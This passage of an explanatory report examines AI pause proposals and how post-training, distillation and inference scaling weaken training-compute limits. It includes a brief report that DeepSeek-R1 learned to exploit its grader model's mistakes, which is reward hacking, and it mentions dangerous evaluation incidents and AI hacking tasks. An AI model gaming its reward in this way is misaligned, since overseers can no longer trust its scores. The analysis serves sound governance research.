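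They described four ways to put the scheme into practice, from public pressure on companies to a legal requirement. They thought a shared auditor for all the main developers was particularly promising. Each company would agree by contract to pause if any participant's model failed, though such an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. They cite an earlier survey of 51 experts, in which 93% said companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts could support that principle without agreeing on what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

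Alaga and Schuett also warned that the tests themselves could be dangerous, because evaluators deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour. The July incident showed they were right to worry. A pause that begins after a failed test can't prevent harm the model causes during the test.

Companies adopted parts of the idea in the conditional promises that Sanders and Casar quote, but no company had to stop because a competitor's model had failed. A company that pauses alone can lose customers and its technical lead. Alaga and Schuett expected developers to accept that risk only if their main competitors took part.

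In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that critics later cited this decision when they called the company unsafe. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer point to a promise to do so regardless of what its competitors do.

OpenAI paused some work after the July incident. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, which took the model out of use without destroying it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Sen. Sanders's office gave OpenAI too little credit when it complained on 3 September that none of the three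 companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour their promises.

Still, this was much narrower than the pause Alaga and Schuett had proposed. OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and its decision did not bind other developers. Their scheme would have required OpenAI to show, before releasing Astra in September, that Astra was not similar to the prototype or that the company had dealt with the danger.

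OpenAI has since introduced a small-scale version of an automatic pause. When monitoring raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This could interrupt a dangerous test much sooner than in July, but it applies only to the activity that triggered the alert and does not require the company to stop training or selling similar models.

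## How far can a finished model be improved by further training?

OpenAI's pause after the July 2026 incident applied to reinforcement learning on models it had already pre-trained. A demand to stop only pre-training would have allowed that work to continue. Since late 2024, reinforcement learning on pre-trained models has produced some of the largest gains in AI, at first using about 1% as much computation as pre-training.

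### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and is several generations old, but its developer published the recipe in unusual detail. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company began with the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step went like this:

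1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in fields such as mathematics and coding, setting out its reasoning before each answer.
2. A simple program graded the answers. It compared a mathematical result with the known solution, or ran computer code against a set of tests, and checked that the answer had the required format.
3. For each question, the training software compared every answer's reward with the average for the group of 16.
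4. It then changed the model's parameters slightly, making the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step uses a short formula:

Advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only if the model can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

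Nobody gave R1-Zero examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its answers grew longer and it increasingly checked its own work, with words such as "wait" and "mistake" becoming five to seven times as common. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek used a longer process for R1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model wrote solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. The company added 200,000 examples of other tasks, fine-tuned the base model on the combined set and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 39.2% for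 the ordinary version of DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model.

R1's post-training took 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $294,000, excluding pre-training and some preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at only 5 to 20% of their top speed during reinforcement learning, because writing answers uses them less efficiently than pre-training does. On that assumption, the post-training used between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1 to 3% of the pre-training total. Even the larger of its two main stages, the training of R1-Zero, would probably have stayed under MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP.

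A second way to estimate the computation is to count the text the model writes. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds the cost of generating each token to the cost of learning from it:

Reinforcement learning FLOP ≈ (2 + 6) × active parameters × tokens

R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly below the 1.8 to 7.2 × 10^22 estimated from chip-hours for this stage. The formula doesn't count grading or the extra computation that long texts require, so its estimate should be somewhat low.

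The gains were uneven. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in a test of practical software engineering, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each solution took so long to check. No simple program can grade an essay, so DeepSeek trained another model to grade writing. R1 began to exploit that model's mistakes, so the company used its scores as rewards only in the last 400 steps of training.

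### How one model passes its abilities to another

Fine-tuning does not involve trial and error. The developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model to predict them token by token, as in pre-training but with far less text. In distillation, a stronger model writes the examples, so the model being trained can copy the stronger model's way of solving each problem instead of having to discover one.

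DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples from R1's training to fine-tune six smaller models that other companies had published. The examples average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for two or three passes takes roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI would require approval. At the chip speeds and rental prices used earlier for Llama, this training would cost a few thousand dollars.

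DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a model of that size. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that this version averaged 58.45 across several benchmarks, while the distilled one averaged 71.55. The French company Mistral ran a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller difference, 60.71 against 58.91. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a model fine-tuned on only 920 of R1's solutions beat three models built from the same base model and trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems.

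*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from a group based mainly at Stanford and the University of Washington, is an even cheaper example. The group collected 59,000 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. In that time, the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, and renting them would cost $10 to $21.

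The software can also make the resulting model, s1-32B, reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop. The model often then finds a mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the AIME, on a set of 500 competition problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
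|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's original model | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| 32B model distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | More than 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Unknown | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means seven more correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues' model beat o1-preview at mathematics but scored far below it on GPQA, a science test that requires much more factual knowledge. About half of the 1,000 example solutions were wrong, according to the researchers' own grader, so the model was probably learning how to work through a problem more than new facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise interprets the result as evidence that the reasoning ability was already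 latent in the pre-trained model.

The $10 to $21 also excludes most of what made s1 possible. Alibaba had paid to pre-train the student, and Google had paid to build the teacher. Choosing the examples also took work, and training on 1,000 chosen at random produced a much worse model. But a developer who already has a good open-weight model and access to a better one does not have to pay to build either.

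### How much pre-training would have had the same effect?

A rise of 20 points on one test is hard to compare with a rise of 10 on another, or with the effect of a larger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement:

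Compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed without the improvement ÷ training compute actually used

For example, suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% on a test, and fine-tuning raises this to 60%. If similar models without fine-tuning reach 60% only at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results for more than a dozen techniques. Most had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. In another example, a small model learned from a larger model's detailed explanations, which produced a gain of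 about 10 and took 2.5% of the original training compute.

These figures are approximate because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. A gain on one test also may not carry over to others. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions but none on many other language tests. Multiplying a model's training compute by the highest of these figures therefore doesn't give a reliable measure of its overall ability.

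OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, showed that reinforcement learning could improve reasoning across several fields. OpenAI published a chart in which o1's mathematics score rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. It did not say how much of either it had used.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, using a curve fitted to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's earlier GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, an ordinary model would need about nine times as much as GPT-4o had used. Across three science and mathematics tests and two companies' models, the estimates ranged from almost no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a central value of about tenfold. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute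 than the models they were based on.

Only part of this gain comes from training. Epoch AI used different versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The two contributions multiply, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. This may overstate training's share, because even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor. A ban on further training would prevent the training share of the gain, while the rest depends on how people run the model.

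Epoch AI gives serious caveats: it had little data, the companies do not disclose which base model they used for each reasoning model, and some test questions may have appeared in the training data. About one in ten of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. Benchmark problems also tend to have clear answers, and such problems suit reinforcement learning best. A tenfold gain is a reasonable estimate for mathematics and science problems in 2024 and 2025, but not for everything people do with AI.

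Even so, a gain of this size would matter a lot for a training limit. A developer who stayed at 10^24 FLOP could match the scores of an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP, which is both PauseAI's limit and the Sanders-Casar threshold.

### From 1% of training to half

Reinforcement learning used little computation at first because developers had only begun to use it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until late 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. In its rough illustration, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new post-training methods could have achieved the same overall performance with $20 million spent on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

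That explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers expected a new model, which left too little time to run the extra experiments and prepare the extra problems for the model to train on. The compute comparison covers only the final training runs. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

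*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone. Epoch AI is less certain about the base models and thinks o3 may have been built on the newer GPT-4.1. If SemiAnalysis is right, a worldwide ban on pre-training in the summer of 2024, just after GPT-4o's release, would not have stopped any of the three later models.

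Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were able to increase the computation for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would reach 10% after four months and equal pre-training after eight. After that, the total compute budget would have to grow almost as quickly as post-training. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

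That flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026, but outsiders cannot check the forecast directly because no compute figure has been published for the model. The wider evidence is consistent with the forecast. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest runs in Epoch AI's database and finds that their compute was still growing exponentially in August 2026. The chart tracks the biggest models, which are not always the best ones, and many of the recent figures are estimates.

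Some developers already use as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites reports that xAI did so for Grok 4, using about 10^26 FLOP for post-training. That is at least 1,000 times what DeepSeek used for R1. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used more computation for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model.

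Smaller developers may still do very little post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a full account for one open model, whose post-training took about 4,000 chip-hours, compared with 235,000 for pre-training. Post-training therefore used 1.7% as much chip time, but only about 0.7% as much computation, because the chips were idle for much of it. A limit measured in FLOP thus restricts post-training less than one measured in chip-hours or money would.

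The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning may also depend on a project's size. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the ideal share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Slightly different splits gave similar results. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, so extending the trend to them is speculative. But if 28% were right for a project of 10^25 FLOP, reinforcement learning would take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 28 times MIRI's post-training limit.

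### One run or a running total?

Whether a training limit, such as those PauseAI and MIRI propose, covers further training depends on whether regulators count each run separately or add up all the compute used to train a model. Suppose the law sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and a developer follows 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training with a series of reinforcement learning runs of 4 × 10^23 FLOP each. Every run is legal if regulators count them separately, but if they keep a running total, the third reinforcement learning run breaks the law by bringing the model to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

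Two existing laws show how a legislator could define a running total of training computation, although both impose duties on developers rather than stopping training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's threshold of 10^26 operations includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modification. The statute also lists reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention the computation used to generate synthetic data (training examples written by AI).

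The EU's AI Act also uses a cumulative total, and its preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities to include. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give developers ways to calculate the figure. One uses the number of chips, their speed and their running time, a method outside researchers also use. *Thomson* (2026) applies it to a family of models and includes 32 extra chips that only ran another AI model to score answers during reinforcement learning. Excluding those chips would lower the total, although the training could not have worked without the scores.

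| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk |
| Includes fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Includes reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Includes generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Training by another company | Apparently added to the original total | New duties if it exceeds one third of the original compute |

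The last row matters most for open-weight models. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times what DeepSeek used to turn its base model into R1. This threshold is sensible for a law about documentation, since it exempts the thousands of firms that make small adjustments. A stop demand that used the same threshold would allow nearly all further training by outside companies.

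California's legislators had earlier considered a separate threshold for modified models. The governor vetoed their bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An Assembly analysis of the bill describes a plan to cover any model made by fine-tuning an already covered one, if the fine-tuning exceeded an amount of computation that a new state agency would set. The agency could have set a low amount. That resembles MIRI's approach, and it doesn't require knowing how much computation went into the original model, a figure its developer may have kept secret.

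Distillation is harder for any of these rules to handle, because the student model starts with its own, much lower compute total. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data. For the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, fine-tuning took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, excluding the student's original pre-training. Generating the examples with a model of R1's size took at least 3 × 10^20 FLOP more, and rather more if the many rejected answers are included. Adding the compute used to produce R1 would bring the total to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well over a thousand times the fine-tuning figure.

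None of these answers is obviously right. The lowest total makes it look as though the student's ability took almost no compute to produce. But if every student inherited its teacher's total, a tiny model trained on a few of R1's answers to sort emails would count as a very large one. The EU's preamble takes a middle position, including the generation of the data but not mentioning the teacher's training. Even with data generation included, distillation is cheap and getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running models to reach a given score on a broad set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, which also reduces the cost of producing reasoning examples.

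### Does the base model still set the limit?

Supporters of limits on pre-training can reply that all these gains depend on a strong base model. R1-Zero started from a base model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and s1's 1,000 examples would have done little for a model that had never learned mathematics. DeepSeek concluded that further progress would need more powerful base models. If so, governments that stop pre-training would limit what post-training can achieve, even if nobody knows exactly where that limit is.

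*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers some direct evidence of a limit to what reinforcement learning can add to a model. The researchers gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and measured how many problems they solved at least once. Reinforcement learning made a model more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it did not extend the range of problems beyond what the base model could solve with enough attempts. This fits the formula for R1-Zero's training, in which a problem that the model never solves provides no signal. A model distilled from R1 did go beyond the range of its own base model.

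But the experiments date from early 2025 and used far smaller models and training runs than those at the leading companies. Making a rare success reliable can also be a large practical gain. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is correct, but it becomes much more useful once it succeeds nearly every time.

Further training can also improve one ability while weakening another. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested models after reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on the length of their answers. One version of Alibaba's Qwen model, trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, improved by 31.1 percentage points on AIME problems when it had to answer within that limit. When it could use 64,000 tokens, it did 25 points worse than before the training. Whether a regulator found the model more or less capable after training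 would therefore have depended on the answer length the test allowed.

Ord doubts that reinforcement learning will keep delivering gains for a reasonable amount of computation, since Grok 4 did not seem much better after 10^26 FLOP of post-training. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he later estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much computation per answer. Epoch AI replies that this estimate rests on very little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Grok 4 is also only one model, and xAI may have used reinforcement learning badly.

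If Ord is right, limits on training become easier to enforce, because a developer who wants a large improvement from reinforcement learning will need a large and visible cluster. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take Meta's 16,384 chips about six months even at the speeds they reached in pre-training, and reinforcement learning is usually slower. An inspector could easily distinguish such a run from routine fine-tuning. In its own pause in August 2026, OpenAI singled out its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which suggests that the company already treats such runs as major projects.

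Distillation remains the exception, because a limit on large post-training runs could stop a company from building a better teacher model but would not stop others from training on the outputs of existing ones. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that outperformed o1-preview on the AIME after it was trained on R1's outputs and then with reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only Google's ordinary programming interface to collect their training examples. Companies can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning or cutting off customers who copy it, but neither measure works for an open-weight model like R1, which anyone can run privately.

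## Does a limit on training also limit inference compute?

A limit on training does not restrict the compute people use to run a finished model. Someone with a private copy of DeepSeek-R1 can let it reason for longer, give it the same problem a thousand times or set a hundred copies to work together. None of this counts as training, because the model's parameters stay the same, but it can improve the results a great deal. A training limit restrains these gains only if they level off at a point that depends on the model's training.

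### Longer answers, more attempts and teams

The simplest method is to let a reasoning model write more before it answers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's chart for o1 shows its AIME score rising from around 20% to around 80% with roughly 100 times as much computation per answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compared pre-training to paying for an employee's schooling, and more inference to giving the employee 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a report instead of ten.

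Another method is to run the model many times and keep the best result. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then for N attempts:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem on average once in 200 attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts, and a 99% chance in 1,000. But someone or something has to recognise the right answer. A program can check computer code or a formal mathematical proof, whereas a person with 1,000 business plans would still have to choose between them.

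Developers can also let several agents share their progress. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested this on 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for chips, checking a mathematical proof by computer and attacking a web browser. Their agents ran on an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters and could score their own work at any time over 12 hours. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the mathematical proof, the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

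Such methods can make up for a weaker model. At equal cost, teams using the Alibaba model beat five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the eight tasks where Wang and colleagues could compare them. *Position*, by Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, describes a model with only 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's o3-mini by combining many lines of reasoning.

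### How fast do the returns diminish?

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 50 separate agents already achieved 81 to 100% of the gain from 100. The researchers explain this with a simple statistical model:

Expected best score ≈ average score + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

By this formula, the best of 100 attempts is about 3.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is about 4.3. A hundred times as much computation therefore adds only 1.3 standard deviations. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which they often don't, but for nine of the 12 tasks it correctly predicted whether teams would beat separate agents.

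Adding agents to a single team can make its results worse. Wang and colleagues tried very large teams on four tasks, and on all four the score fell when they increased the team from 64 to 100 agents. One reason may be that agents influence each other and settle on the same idea. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. For some teams, that number cannot exceed a fixed limit, however many agents are added.

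Teams of agents also cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares them with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If 90% of a task can be done in parallel, any number of agents can finish it at most ten times faster than one agent. If only half can be done in parallel, the limit is two times faster.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that each doubling of the number of tokens used in a run added about the same amount to the success rate. If going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds three percentage points, the next three points take another 2 million and the three after that take another 4 million. Still, about 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and a run with a limit of 50 million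 cost only about $10 on average.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared several fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than testers normally allow and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The gains in the table are averages across the six models.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
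|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because testers already allow large budgets on software tests. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The mathematics result is uncertain because it covers only 12 problems. The method was also lenient, because any correct submission counted as a success, and in half the runs the software gave the model feedback on whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without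 it.

Newer models generally benefited more from larger inference budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a similar pattern for hacking. AISI estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the best current models complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from about 2 hours to 14.

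Part of this effect arises because longer tasks need more compute. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on the same task, relative to the cost of having a person do it. A cap on tokens per task would therefore stop a week of routine programming before it stopped a short but intensive search for a way to break into a bank.

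Cost is another limit, though a temporary one. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord raised the concern that running costs may be growing along with the length of the tasks agents can finish. Epoch AI objects that his comparison included only models that were the best available when released, and estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens to reach that score, for about a third of the cost. A use of AI that is too expensive for most people when a stop begins may therefore be affordable a few years later, if hardware and methods keep improving.

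### Fifty million answers and one proof

Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters writes 10^5 tokens to answer a hard question, about as many words as a novel. By the formula for inference:

2 × 10^11 × 10^5 = 2 × 10^16 FLOP

Fifty million such answers take an estimated 10^24 FLOP, as much as the largest training run MIRI's draft would permit, and the actual figure would be higher for answers this long. OpenAI could generate the answers, which total 5 trillion tokens, in 50 days at the rate of 100 billion tokens a day that Altman once reported. No training limit would apply, however many more it generated. Aguirre's separate cap on inference speed would still allow one system to produce all 50 million in under three hours.

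The danger from a given amount of computation depends on how a company uses it. Giving 50 million customers one answer each does not amount to having a more capable model. The same computation matters much more if the company uses it on a single problem whose solution a computer can check.

OpenAI did this in September 2026, on a smaller scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for decades whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by AI agents that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours. Writing a version that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

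The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. If the 10,000 agents wrote all of these, each averaged about 13 million tokens, or 41 per second. OpenAI has not said how many parameters the model has, but writing the tokens would have taken 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP with 10^11 active parameters, or 2.6 × 10^23 with 10^12. The larger estimate is about a quarter of MIRI's limit for a training run. Neither estimate includes the compute used to read text, which could add a lot.

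Many organisations could have afforded the price. OpenAI's agents wrote 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried that week, and the software developer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

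The result does not show how much of this success came from inference, because the model was also new. OpenAI had started training it on 28 August, described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched the agents to a further trained version during the search. OpenAI did not report how far 10,000 agents running Astra, or a single agent running the new model, would have got. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours, which suggests that the model was very strong even with far fewer agents.

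People also moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them the solution to the related problem and passed useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. A ban on training from 1 September would have denied OpenAI the later version of the model, but the company could still have run all 10,000 agents on the earlier one.

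### Ord's argument about training thresholds

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord considered what this kind of scaling means for regulation. Forethought published the essay in February 2025, and GovAI published a second version as a report that October. He began with press reports that developers had gained little from pre-training models much larger than GPT-4, possibly because they were running out of good data. If developers turned to inference instead, he thought the consequences would depend on whether they used it to serve customers or to train the next model.

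For inference in deployment, Ord suggested a rule of thumb. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and earlier research had found that ten times as much inference often improved performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. He took a value in the middle:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual computation per answer. Those four extra orders of magnitude of inference improve performance as much as 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training would, so the model performs as if it had been trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The model would be within MIRI's training limit but would perform like one trained with far more than the 10^25 FLOP threshold used by PauseAI and the Sanders-Casar Act.

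Few people could afford this much inference for everything they do, but a criminal group could spend 100,000 times the normal amount on the one problem it wanted to solve. Ord also points out that companies can spread inference across many sites, while a large training run works best in one place. Governments that watch only the biggest data centres could therefore miss heavy inference use.

Other effects would make AI less disruptive. If a company needs 100 times as much computation for every answer, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a human-level system might cost $10,000 an hour instead of $1. At that price, he said, it would change the economy much more slowly, and researchers could study it before it became widespread. Anyone who stole the model would still have to pay to run it.

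Inference used in training is harder to analyse. A developer can have a model reason at length to write high-quality training data, then pre-train a new model on the best of it. That might solve the data shortage and allow pre-training to grow again. A limit on large training runs would still apply to the new model, so this version of the argument does not undermine the limit.

The other possibility is a repeated cycle, which Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification:

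1. A developer amplifies a model's abilities by giving it much more computation per answer.
2. The developer trains a new model to produce equally good answers without the extra computation.
3. The new model goes through the same process.

DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of positions before every move. The developers then trained it to choose the same moves without the search. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version 100–0. It stopped improving after 40 days. By then it played at a professional level without search, and far better than any person when it was allowed to search.

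Ord thinks a similar cycle for language models could sharply speed up progress and might amount to recursive self-improvement, but it could also stop working after a few rounds. A simple rule decides who won a game of Go, but most of what people ask language models to do has no comparable rule.

A limit on individual training runs would handle such a cycle especially poorly. Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model took only about a fifth of the computation at which MIRI's draft requires approval. If each round took about as much, a developer could repeat the process many times without needing permission, and generating the training examples would apparently count as inference. A running total that included data generation would work better. The EU's AI Act uses such a total, but Ord notes that it requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the market, so a company could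 go through many rounds in private.

### From "breaking" to "complicate"

In the February version, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatens to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. In October, he wrote that it would "complicate" them. He kept the example of the 10^24 FLOP model but added that governments need not abandon thresholds. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that used a lot of training compute.

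He also changed his mind somewhat about open-weight models. In February he expected them to become less dangerous, because their users would have to pay for so much inference. In the October report he added an exception for someone who needs good performance on just a few tasks, such as learning how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. More of the models in circulation could be good enough for that person. He also added that nobody had yet seen a company successfully use repeated amplification and distillation for language models, which he said "should give pause".

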